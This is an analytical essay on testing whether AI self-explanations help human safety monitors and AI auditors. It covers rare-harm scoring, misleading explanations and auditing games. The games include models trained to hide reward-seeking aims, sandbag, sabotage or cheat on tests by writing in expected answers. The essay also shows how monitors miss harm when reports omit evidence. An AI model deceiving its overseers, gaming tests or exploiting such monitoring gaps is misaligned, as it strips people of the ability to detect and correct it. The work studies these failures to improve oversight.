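The researchers then trained the models to write better explanations, using reports that listed the likely causes of a behaviour and the edits that had demonstrated them. The new explanations, which were specific and confidently worded but often wrong, helped the weakest predictors and made the strongest ones worse.

The same explanation can improve one reader's predictions and worsen another's. Suppose that an explanation points to the right prediction 65% of the time and that every reader follows it. A reader who would score 55% without it rises to 65%, and a reader who would score 75% without it falls to 65%. An evaluator therefore has to know how well the intended readers predict without the explanation.

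A further test suggests that training can teach a model to give an explanation without teaching it when that explanation is true. Users gave their opinion before asking the model to judge a dispute. After training, Qwen3-8B attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, and in 82% of the cases where it had made no difference. Because these rates are so close, a reader learns almost nothing from the explanation about whether the opinion changed the verdict. A much larger model improved more, from 59% to 68% correct across this and a similar test.

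Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and those of Mayne and colleagues to the tasks. Someone who reads that a model judged a patient by age and chest pain knows which facts to look at in the next patient. An odd reply to a long, messy prompt can have many causes, and an explanation may name one that has nothing to do with the edit in question. A coding agent's work looks more like the second task, so the web company shouldn't expect gains of 30% from its agent's self-explanations until it has measured them.

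### When a predictor model can stand in for a person

Researchers want to use predictor models in place of human participants because the models can make thousands of predictions in an afternoon. This is sometimes appropriate. If the claim is only that a text contains usable information about a model's behaviour, it is enough to show that a predictor does better with the text than without it, provided the text doesn't leak the answer. If a program will read the explanations in practice, testing with that program tests the explanations on their actual reader.

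A claim about what people learn from explanations needs more than tests in which a language model stands in for human readers. The best evidence for this substitution comes from Chen and colleagues (2023), who compared GPT-4 with human annotators using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On factual questions, GPT-4 agreed with people (0.49) about as well as people agreed with each other (0.50), while its predecessor agreed with them less (0.34). But the annotators had passed an entrance test and could ask the researchers for help. Their judgments of what an explanation implied also do not show that it improved their predictions.

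Where researchers have measured improvement in both models and people, the results match poorly. In Hong and Roth's study, models gained far more from the same explanations than students did. A model also doesn't tire after 700 words, and it may have information about other language models that a programmer lacks. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that three leading models had trouble inferring why users sent their messages and how they reacted to the replies, so asking a model to imitate a typical user may not help much.

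Before relying on a predictor model, the web company should therefore try it on a sample for which it also has human results. Suppose the agent can explain itself in three forms, and the company measures how many percentage points each form adds to the accuracy of its programmers and of two predictor models:

| Form of self-explanation | Programmers | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence summary | +3 | +6 | +5 |
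| List of the facts that influenced the decision | +8 | +13 | +9 |
| Full reasoning text | +1 | +4 | +18 |

Model A exaggerates every gain but ranks the three forms in the same order as the programmers' results. Model B is almost exactly right about the list but would lead the company to choose the form that helps its programmers least. Model A is the better substitute, although a model that ranked the forms at random would match the programmers' order one time in six, or one time in 24 if there were a fourth form.

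The sample should include a few explanations that are persuasive but false, because a predictor that isn't fooled by them will approve texts that mislead people. The company should also check that the predictor and the programmers are about equally accurate without an explanation, since Karvonen and colleagues found that the same text can help a weak reader and harm a strong one. The predictor should come from a different model family than the agent, because in the study by Mayne and colleagues, a Gemma predictor seemed to favour explanations by Gemma models.

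If model A passes, the company can use it to discard poor drafts and find altered cases worth asking about, then test the best one or two drafts on programmers. It should still test programmers directly to get any figure it reports about them. It also has to compare the model with programmers again whenever the task or the model changes. A model that matched people on password files may not match them on deleted data, and a newer, stronger version may be a worse substitute for them than the old one.

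## Where assumptions about lay users fail for safety monitoring

Programmers who predict what the coding agent will do mostly protect their own time and files. Suppose the web company also appoints a safety monitor, a person whose job is to detect harmful or unintended behaviour by an AI system. She reviews what every programmer's agent does and can block an action or investigate it. If the company gives her its existing prediction test, it will be relying on research that was mostly about lay users, people without training in AI, and whose assumptions suit them better than her.

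| Assumption in most user studies | The monitor's situation |
|---|---|
| The reader has little time and wants a short, selective account | She has little time for each action, but must find out what a short account omits |
| The system has no stake in what the reader believes | Training may have favoured explanations that make actions look harmless |
| Typical behaviour is what matters | One rare action can do more damage than thousands of ordinary ones can make up for |
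| Average accuracy is the right score | Somebody who never expects harm is almost always right |
| One person watches one decision at a time | She follows many agents, and several harmless steps can add up to a harmful one |

### Why the better monitor can get the lower score

Suppose the company's agents take 10,000 actions in a week, and ten of them are harmful. One reader expects every action to be harmless. Another catches eight of the harmful actions but flags 1% of the harmless ones.

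| | Always expects good behaviour | Looks for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions caught (of 10) | 0 | 8 |
| Harmless actions flagged (of 9,990) | 0 | about 100 |
| Correct predictions | 99.9% | 99.0% |

Ranking these readers by accuracy puts the trusting reader, who catches nothing, above the watchful one. Normalised gain makes the watchful reader look even worse. If an explanation turned the trusting reader into the watchful one, accuracy would fall from 0.9990 to 0.9898, and the normalised gain would be −0.0092 / 0.0010 = −9.2. An evaluator would conclude that the explanation had been extremely harmful.

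The programmers in the company's specification faced a milder version of this problem, because 5 in 100 of their tasks exposed a key. When only one action in 1,000 is harmful, an ordinary test may not measure the relevant skill at all. A random sample of 100 actions will contain no harmful ones about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰), and both readers could then get a nearly perfect score. Researchers therefore often test monitors with planted behaviours, which are hidden habits they have deliberately trained into a model.

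The company needs to know how often the watchful reader raises a false alarm as well as how much harm she catches, because false alarms take time to investigate. She flags about 108 actions, of which only 8 (7%) are harmful. At 20 minutes each, the investigations take 36 hours. The company loses eight hours to each exposed key, so she would save it 64 hours if all 8 harmful actions were exposed keys. If she flagged 3% of the harmless actions instead of 1%, the investigations would take about 103 hours, which is more than they would save.

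### Easier to predict but harder to correct

Adding more harmful cases to a prediction test doesn't solve the whole problem, because people who can predict a system well may still fail to correct its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports this result from experiments with 3,800 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers.

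Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple statistical model. Everyone who had the model saw the same eight facts about each apartment and the same predicted prices. The researchers varied whether the model used two of the facts or all eight, and whether people could see its formula. The shorter formula was:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

In the first experiment, people studied ten apartments on New York's Upper West Side and then judged 12 new ones. For each new apartment, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. The last two apartments had more bathrooms than bedrooms, a layout the model greatly overvalued. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model valued it at about $1.5 million, including $700,000 for the two extra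 bathrooms.

People who saw the eight-fact formula were the worst at guessing the model's predictions, worse even than people who saw no formula. People who saw the two-fact formula were the best (p < .001). But people who saw either formula stayed closer to the inflated price of the invented apartment than people who saw none (p = .003), and the number of facts in the formula made no significant difference to this result.

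Three more experiments varied the procedure. The last column shows whether people who saw a formula corrected the model less on apartments with one bedroom and three bathrooms.

| Experiment | People | What was different | Less correction with a visible formula? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | Original procedure | Yes (p = .003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices ten times lower | Yes (p < .001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they learned about the model | No difference (p = .85) |
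| 4, without a warning | 397 | People did not guess the model's prediction | Yes, on two apartments (p < .001 for each) |
| 4, with a warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No clear difference (p = .996 and p = .10) |

In the first two experiments, people who couldn't see a formula had a less accurate mental model, which seems to have helped them. They apparently assumed that the model would allow for the odd layout, so they guessed a lower prediction than it made. That guess was still on the screen when they estimated the price themselves. This can't be the whole explanation, because the difference persisted in the fourth experiment, where nobody guessed the model's prediction. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the formula's numbers also distracted people from the layout.

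The finding is limited because the researchers measured how far people moved away from the model's price, not whether they noticed a mistake, and an invented apartment has no true price. They also used a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which had sold for $649,000 and which the two-fact model valued at $1.19 million. In the first two experiments, people who saw a formula estimated this apartment's price less accurately than people who didn't see one, but their estimates were not significantly closer to the model's prediction. People who had no model made better estimates than people who had one.

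Even so, the experiments separate predicting what a model will do from recognising when that is a problem, and a monitor needs both skills. Someone who knows the formula can calculate the model's prediction, but has to know something about apartments to see that it is absurd. Similarly, the company's monitor may get full marks on a prediction test by correctly predicting that an agent will upload a log file, and still not realise that the file contains customers' addresses.

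Using the warning message requires knowing which cases need it. Software can easily flag an apartment with more bathrooms than bedrooms, but if it could flag harmful actions as reliably, the company would have little need for a monitor. The procedure in the third experiment doesn't require this knowledge. The monitor could decide what a task should involve before seeing what the agent did, although with 10,000 actions a week she could do this only for a sample.

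### What a short account leaves out

A lay user usually has one question and wants the few facts that answer it. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) argue that no single explanation suits everyone. A simplified story may be enough for some people affected by a decision, but auditors and regulators may demand rigorous documentation, and these groups' interests partly conflict.

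In one of their examples, a bank refuses a woman a loan. The bank tells her it would have approved the loan if she had had a higher income, spent ten more years in the same job and asked for less money. It deliberately leaves out that it would also have approved the loan if she had been a man.

A bank's explanation to a rejected applicant can be true but omit that her sex affected the decision. The explanation still tells her what to change before she applies again, and she may even predict the next decision correctly. An auditor looking for discrimination needs the omitted fact, and won't find it by checking whether each sentence in the explanation is true. A prediction test would reveal the omission only if it included two applicants who were identical except for their sex.

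The assumption that readers have little time does hold for monitors. Reading 10,000 actions would take 83 hours at 30 seconds each, so the company's monitor also has to start from short accounts. But she needs to be able to open the full record behind any of them, and to choose some records at random instead of relying on the agent's summary to identify the important ones. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues likewise suggest hiding a model's internal details until someone asks for them, though they did not test this.

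Evaluators can test readers with accounts of an agent's actions that are accurate but omit the one harmful step, and record whether readers open the full record and whether they find the step there. A reader who predicts the agent's behavior well from complete accounts may do badly on these.

### Explanations that make false claims more convincing

Most explanations in earlier user studies came from methods such as saliency maps, which nobody had trained to win the reader's approval. But if reviewers tend to approve a language model agent's actions when its explanations are reassuring, and developers train the agent on those approvals, reassuring explanations will become more common whether or not they are true. This can happen without any intention to deceive.

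Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, measured how much more a false claim changes people's beliefs when it comes with a false explanation. In their experiment, 589 people rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, they saw feedback from an AI system and could change their answer. One group saw only a verdict of "true" or "false", which was sometimes wrong. The other group also saw a reason for the verdict, written by GPT-3, an early large language model. The table shows how wrong verdicts changed people's ratings, in points on the five-point scale.

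| | False headline, labelled true | True headline, labelled false |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the wrong verdict alone | +0.71 | −1.72 |
| Additional effect of the explanation | +0.32 | −0.72 |

The explanations made the wrong verdicts over 40% more effective at misleading people. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were not clearly protected, and after reading a false explanation they believed false headlines slightly more than other people did. People who did better on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers were not significantly harder to mislead either. People believed a false headline somewhat less (by 0.35 points) when the explanation, even if true, would not have proved the verdict. For true headlines, this kind of faulty logic made no significant difference.

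Danry and colleagues also report that false explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. An honest explanation may often confirm what the reader already thinks, which leaves less room for the rating to change, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that false explanations are better arguments.

The experiment differs from monitoring in several ways. The explanations were about the news, not about the AI system's own behaviour, and the researchers had selected the ones that fitted the headlines best. Participants learned only afterwards that some of the feedback was deceptive, whereas someone monitoring an agent expects problems from the start. She can also check some of the agent's claims, for example by opening a file that it says contained no personal data. She has much less to check when the agent explains its motive, such as that it opened the file to look for a spelling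 mistake.

When harm is rare, an ordinary test is especially unlikely to detect false explanations. If ten of 10,000 actions are harmful, an explanation that is false of those ten and true of the rest is 99.9% accurate. On a random sample of actions, it would probably improve readers' predictions and increase their trust, even though it is wrong about every action the monitor is meant to catch. The rate of highly misleading self-explanations that Mayne and colleagues found is also an average over ordinary decisions, so it doesn't show how often explanations of harmful actions mislead.

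### Many agents and many steps

The apartment and headline experiments presented one case at a time, and each case contained everything people needed to judge it. The cases a monitor judges are often connected. For example, an agent repairing a login page might have a good reason to read the password file at step 12. At step 90, it might send a diagnostic report to an outside company, as programmers often do. Each step looks acceptable on its own, but if the report contains the passwords, together they cause a serious leak. A monitor who judges each step separately could miss the leak even if nearly all of their judgments are correct.

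A safety monitor also needs a separate mental model of each agent she watches. When something goes wrong in a project that three agents have worked on, she has to decide which one to investigate, perhaps days later. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) comes closer to this situation. Participants played six games in which several AI advisers made recommendations at each decision. After each game, they rated how much they would trust each adviser and described when they believed it had been wrong. An evaluator could ask a monitor the same questions about several coding agents and compare her answers with the agents' actual errors. However, the players made the decisions themselves, while a monitor mostly watches others act.

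A company may appoint a second monitor to catch harmful actions the first one misses. If each catches 80% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, together they will catch 96%. But two people who read the same misleading explanation will tend to miss the same actions. Levy and colleagues found that readers of reasoning texts often agreed on a wrong answer, so the real figure could be much closer to 80%. Testing monitors one at a time can't show how much a second one adds.

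### Inexperienced readers and unsuitable tests

Some of these failures do not depend on the participants' inexperience, so using trained monitors would not prevent them. The rare-event calculation gives the same result for a student and a security engineer, because the fault lies in the score. The apartment experiments also suggest that inexperience is not the cause, because the harm from seeing the formula disappeared when the procedure changed, although the participants were no more expert.

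In the writing-assistant experiment by Rismani and colleagues, people who had learned how the assistant worked left more errors in their letters. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers deliberately recruited people who knew little about such tools, and only 72 of 295 applicants qualified. Experienced users might have reacted differently to the longer video.

But ignorance of AI is a poor explanation for the errors themselves. These were spelling and grammar mistakes, which the researchers chose because they are easy to recognise and fix. All the participants used English daily at work or in their studies, and all noticed mistakes in the suggestions. One person who had watched the longer video felt able to "either use the suggestions effectively or dismiss them if they are bad". That group also found the assistant easier to use, but the difference was not significant after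 correction for the number of ratings compared. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they requested, accepted or edited suggestions.

Rismani and colleagues offer another explanation besides overtrust, which is that people writing an everyday letter against the clock may reasonably care more about finishing it than about checking every suggestion. The letter was for a job at a fictional employer, so a missed error had no consequences for the writer. Checking is a monitor's main task, which could make monitors more careful. On the other hand, two in five of the assistant's suggestions contained a mistake, while the company's monitor has to stay alert through about a thousand harmless actions for each harmful one. The experiment therefore gives little idea of how many harmful actions a professional monitor would miss.

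Direct evidence that experience with AI helps is also weak. In the Ms. Pacman study, Towers and colleagues concluded that none of five characteristics (knowledge of AI, knowledge of the game, age, gender and education) predicted how well people identified an agent's goal. Their result doesn't quite justify this conclusion, because the characteristics together accounted for 22% of the variation in accuracy, whereas five unrelated variables would account for about 5% by chance in a sample of 100. The 22% could still be due to chance if the analysis split the characteristics into many categories, and it doesn't isolate the effect of knowing about AI. Levy and colleagues found no advantage for people who used AI more often or already knew about reasoning texts.

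Neither study tested specialists. Someone who uses a chatbot every day has not necessarily practised looking for faults in an agent's work. Monitors may also lack expertise that has nothing to do with AI. To recognise a leak of customer data, the company's monitor needs to know which data are confidential and how programmers normally handle them. The studies therefore show that familiarity with AI is a poor way to select monitors, but they do not show that training and practice are useless.

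Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' account of how they designed their experiments contains a small sign that expertise helps. They chose the apartments with too many bathrooms because they could see in the formula that it put an unreasonably high value on bathrooms. Seeing the formula thus helped the researchers find a mistake, even though it made participants less likely to correct one. The researchers knew how such formulas fail, but their task was also different. They could search the whole formula for weaknesses at their leisure, while participants had to judge one apartment after another.

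Most of the lay users in Anderson and colleagues' study failed to describe the agent's flaw. They may not have known what an unjustified penalty looks like, or they may have missed it because nobody asked them to look for faults. A study could separate these explanations by asking both lay users and experienced monitors to predict the agent's next action in one task and search for faults in the agent in another. If both groups find more faults when asked to search, the original task was partly to blame. If the experienced monitors still find many more than the lay users, experience matters too.

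### When the ordinary user is the monitor

Studies of lay users remain relevant because ordinary users supervise many agents. When a coding agent asks for permission to run a command, often only the programmer who started the task sees the request. If she approves a harmful command, a professional monitor may find out hours later or never. She is also busy with other work, as participants in the writing-assistant experiment were with the letter. A study of lay users under time pressure may therefore match her situation better than a study of specialists working without distractions.

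Some of these assumptions also fail for a programmer who approves an agent's commands. She rarely sees a harmful command, and the agent's explanation of a command may be wrong. Her company should therefore include harmful requests and false explanations when it tests its programmers, even if they don't think of themselves as safety monitors. It should also have them approve or reject these requests during real work, because someone who spots a dangerous command in a test may approve the same command after reviewing dozens of requests that afternoon.

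## Designing an evaluation for safety monitors

Suppose the web company wants to know whether its safety monitor would catch more harm if the coding agent explained each action. The monitor can't supply enough answers for a test by herself, so the company recruits 40 security engineers who know how programmers handle confidential data. Each engineer judges 100 cases. Each case consists of one action by the agent and a transcript of its instructions, messages and earlier actions.

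The company can run the test in four steps:

1. Choose failures with a known answer. The company trains a copy of the agent to slip access keys into diagnostic reports, and records it doing so. It adds real incidents that it has already investigated.
2. Mix them with ordinary behaviour at a stated rate, here 10 harmful cases in 100. Some harmless cases should look odd, for example because the agent opens a password file for a good reason. Otherwise engineers can do well by flagging anything unusual.
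3. Divide the engineers at random. Twenty see only the transcript. The other 20 see the same transcript and the agent's explanation, exactly as the agent wrote it, and get no extra time.
4. Score detections at a fixed rate of false alarms. Engineers rate each case from 0 (harmless) to 10 (certainly harmful) and name the harm they suspect. A high rating for a harmful case counts as a detection only if they name the right harm.

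The company first has to decide how many false alarms it can afford. Flagging 1% of the harmless actions already costs about 33 hours of investigation a week, so it compares the two groups at 1%. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Rating that counts as a flag | Transcript only: harm detected (of 200) | Transcript only: false alarms (of 1,800) | With explanation: harm detected (of 200) | With explanation: false alarms (of 1,800) |
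|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or more | 70 (35%) | 9 (0.5%) | 88 (44%) | 18 (1%) |
| 8 or more | 100 (50%) | 18 (1%) | 112 (56%) | 54 (3%) |
| 7 or more | 120 (60%) | 54 (3%) | 132 (66%) | 108 (6%) |

If a rating of 8 counts as a flag in both groups, the engineers with explanations detect 56% of harmful actions and those with only the transcript detect 50%, but the engineers with explanations also raise three times as many false alarms. To keep false alarms at 1% in both groups, the company has to use a cut-off of 9 for the engineers with explanations and 8 for those with only the transcript. Detection is then 44% with explanations and 50% without. The explanations made the engineers more suspicious of all actions without making them better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones.

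The drop could be due to chance, because its standard error is about 5 points even if all the answers are independent. The company can't conclude that explanations do harm, but it also has no evidence that they help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60%, it would need about 380 judgements of harmful cases per group, and more if some engineers are much better than others.

The company should report the rate of harmful cases in the test because it affects how likely a flag is to be right. In the test, 100 of the 118 flags from the transcript-only group were right. At work, where harm is much rarer, most of their flags would be false alarms. Engineers might also miss a larger share of harmful cases at work, since people who rarely see them may stop expecting them. Giving a few engineers a longer test with 1% harmful cases would show whether this happens.

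*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a test for AI programs that monitor other models, reports missed misbehaviour and false alarms separately, which is enough to reveal a trade-off between them. But when one monitor misses less and another raises fewer false alarms, the simplest way to choose between them is to compare how much misbehaviour each misses at the same false-alarm rate.

### Auditing games

The engineers judge one action at a time, whereas investigators in an auditing game receive a whole model with a planted behaviour and have to identify that behaviour.

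Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a language model to try to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the aim (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). The teams' methods included sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into labelled features (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, *The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026). Four teams are too few to show how much any one tool helped, and a team that has learned the answer can't play again.

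AI investigators can play as often as researchers like. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), an AI agent with similar tools won the same game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas, and pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, and a search of the training data were both key to winning. But the researchers had developed the agent on this game, so it might do worse on a new one.

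Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models for another AI model to investigate. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had learned not to confess it. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the target model, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour and succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools.

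Three of the tools use unusual ways of getting a model to write. Text completion has the model continue a plain document instead of a chat, user sampling has it write the user's next message, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer.

| Extra tool | Planted behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, user sampling or prefilling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Text completion, with a second model writing the inputs | 58.0% |
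| User sampling, with a second model writing the inputs | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a second model writing the inputs | 51.6% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The best tools worked entirely from outside the model. Tools that read or changed the model's internal activity helped mainly on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing. On those models, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confessing, they lowered it by 3 to 4 points.

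Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without helping the investigator. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. In other cases the investigator hardly used the tool or followed false leads. For example, making a model "more honest" often led it to admit to faults it didn't have. An evaluator who checked only whether the tool's output contained relevant information would have overrated the tool.

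The success rates also leave out false alarms. Every model in AuditBench had a planted behaviour, so the investigator never had to decide that nothing was wrong, and it was not penalised for nine wrong guesses. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included harmless models in a game about models that hide their abilities. A team of three or four people with 160 working hours classified only one of five models correctly. They missed one of the two models that hid their abilities and wrongly flagged all three harmless ones, which had odd but harmless habits. One team and a handful of models can't establish a detection rate, but the result shows that counting only correct detections would be misleading.

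### Unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested interpretability tools on behaviour that nobody had planted. They gave a model thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, and collected 30 responses to each. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, looked for unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of the responses. It then suggested causes and tested them by editing the prompt, collecting 30 new responses and measuring how often the behaviour still occurred.

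One prompt contained a short function, randomNum(max, min), that multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, for instance as 2 to 9. When the investigator renamed the two parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the model made the error in only 1 of 30 responses. The original names had apparently caused the error. Removing the surrounding code made almost no difference, and the error rate was still about 73% after adding a comment that explained what the parameters did.

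The researchers turned these experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discarded the rest. Renaming the parameters changed the rate by 83 points, so they labelled that claim true. The wide gap between the thresholds is sensible, because a difference between two sets of 30 responses can have a standard error of 13 points. But the 30% minimum also excludes rare behaviour, such as an agent leaking a key once in a thousand runs.

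A predictor model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. In some conditions it could also consult one of three tools up to five times. All three read activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text:

- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
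- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words, and its training rewards descriptions from which a second model can reconstruct the activation.
- A sparse autoencoder, the kind of tool used in the auditing games, lists the labelled features that are most active at chosen points in the text.

The table shows the results for 1,294 claims about Gemma. The score is the probability that the predictor rates a random true claim as more likely than a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

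| What the predictor had | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

None of the tools improved on the transcript, and two clearly worsened Gemini's performance. The result was the same for a second target model and with more tool calls. The score is less suited to safety monitors because it averages over all possible false-alarm rates, including rates too high for any company to tolerate. A tool that helped only when false alarms were rare might barely change it.

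The predictors did use the tools. In the randomNum case, the natural-language autoencoder described the model as generating a number "between min and max", which helped the predictor recognize that the names mattered, according to a summary of the study by Anthropic. In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel the user had never mentioned, after copying the name from the default setting of an unrelated function in the prompt. The predictor was right when it had only the transcript, but the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers and led it to predict wrongly that changing the default would make no difference.

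The tools usually described both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour, but not the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's explanations included the causal link for only three of 479 claims where the edit changed the behaviour. Similarly, a monitor who reads that an agent was "thinking about" passwords and about a diagnostic report still doesn't know whether one led to the other.

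### Why planted and natural behaviours give different answers

The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier auditing games. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) found that AI investigators with the paper's tool uncovered the cause of the Marks model's misbehaviour more often than those without it.

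Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the activations reveal beyond what is in the prompt. Training a model intensively on one narrow habit leaves traces of that habit in its activations even when the conversation is about something else. If a model with a secret word is discussing the weather and its activations keep pointing to "ship", an investigator can guess the word. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is usually already in the prompt, as the names "max" and "min" were, so an investigator learns nothing new from a tool that reports them.

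*Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that fits this account, although the researchers planted the behaviour. They trained 720 models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, using a hidden rule based on one to four of the ten facts in the prompt. An AI investigator saw ten decisions and had to predict others. Sparse autoencoders again gave no reliable benefit, perhaps because all the relevant facts were in plain view and the investigator needed to know which ones the model used. Methods that measure how strongly each fact affects the answer improved predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points, but only when the model gave no explanation or a false one. When models had learned to explain their rule truthfully, asking them worked at least as well as any tool. Karvonen and colleagues did not test methods that measure the effect of each fact, so their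 negative result doesn't extend to all interpretability tools.

How easily tools find a planted behaviour also depends on how researchers plant it. Szablewski and colleagues gave small models three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each habit appeared about equally often under every method. The tools' success still varied widely between methods, and the method that made one habit easiest to find was often not the one that made another easiest to find. When a new model learned a habit only by imitating the outputs of a model that already had it, activation oracles identified the habit 16% of the time on average, compared with 41% for models trained directly. Habits also tended to be harder to find when they were mixed into a late stage of the model's original training, which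 is closer to how an unwanted habit might arise in practice.

Tests with planted behaviours can also make a tool look worse than it is, because crude training can damage a model's general abilities. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 of the models with harmless habits using the logit lens, a tool that translates a model's unfinished computation into words. The lens revealed the habit better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). Since planted behaviours can raise or lower a tool's score, an evaluator can't correct for them by subtracting a fixed amount, and should instead plant each behaviour in several ways and report the results separately. The web company should therefore train at least two or three copies of the agent to leak keys, each by a different method.

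### When nobody can check the answer

One objection to all these tests is that they use questions researchers can answer without an explanation, by editing the prompt and seeing what happens. Researchers need explanations for the questions whose answers they can't check. For example, a model may behave well because it suspects that it is being tested, but not mention this, and no edit to the prompt directly reveals the suspicion. A tool's success on questions with known answers might therefore have no bearing on the questions that matter.

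Karvonen and colleagues defend their test as a proxy, accepting that it is not useful in itself. Its questions, like the real ones, are about why a model did something odd. A tool that does better on the test may deserve more trust elsewhere, and they regard failure as a bad sign for harder cases. They concede that the proxy is only as good as the overlap between the causes researchers can test by editing prompts and the causes people use the tools to find.

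That overlap may be too small to support the defence. Like a planted secret word, an unspoken suspicion doesn't appear in the transcript, and the tools are relatively good at finding such things. A tool that can't identify which words in a prompt caused an error might still find the suspicion. Its failure is better evidence that it couldn't establish whether the suspicion caused the good behaviour, which is harder and often more important.

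Fraser-Taliente and colleagues couldn't observe a model's suspicions, so they checked their tool against predictions of when the model should be more suspicious. The tool reported suspicion more often in test conversations than in real ones, and less often after they rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. This is useful evidence, but a tool that only reacted to artificial-looking text would produce the same pattern. The tool also makes up details, such as a king who appears nowhere in the text, so a single report of suspicion is weak evidence.

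For a company's safety monitor, the first half of the objection is weaker than it sounds. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $2 on an investigation by editing prompts, so investigating all 10,000 weekly actions would cost about $20,000. It would also take time, and the company can't safely repeat an action that deletes a customer's data. Explanations that reliably helped the company pick out the 100 actions most worth investigating would be valuable, even though it could check any one of them. Tests with known answers directly measure how well explanations serve this use, so they need no argument about proxies.

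Some researchers reply that interpretability tools are meant to suggest explanations, which people then test by other means. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour. They described only the behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five possible causes. In each case, the published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. To show that a tool is good at suggesting causes, an evaluator should therefore compare its suggestions with those of a capable model that hasn't used it.

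### People or AI as investigators

An AI investigator, like a predictor model, is the right test subject when an AI program will do the monitoring, and it is also reasonable for comparing many tools. But neither AuditBench nor the study by Karvonen and colleagues tested human readers, so their results don't show what a tool would do for the company's monitor. The AI agents in the Marks game sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a person wouldn't. People also tire of reading output that an AI can process in seconds.

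Human investigators are also still needed when an AI's summary can omit the evidence. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An AI auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts of conversations with the models, along with scores and a report on each model. A human researcher with two hours to examine this material identified all five models correctly, but the AI's reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs. The AI's notes on individual transcripts had almost always flagged the sabotage, but its reports left those cases out and the averages obscured them among many milder faults. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The study tested one expert in one auditing game, and the saboteurs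 were not trained to hide what they did.

If the company uses an AI program to screen all 10,000 actions and a human monitor to judge the ones it flags, it should test the two together as well as separately. Suppose the program flags 80% of the harmful actions and the monitor recognises 70% of those. Together they catch 56%. Better explanations for the monitor could raise that figure to 80% at most, because she never sees the other 20%. She should therefore also read a random sample of the actions that the program did not flag.
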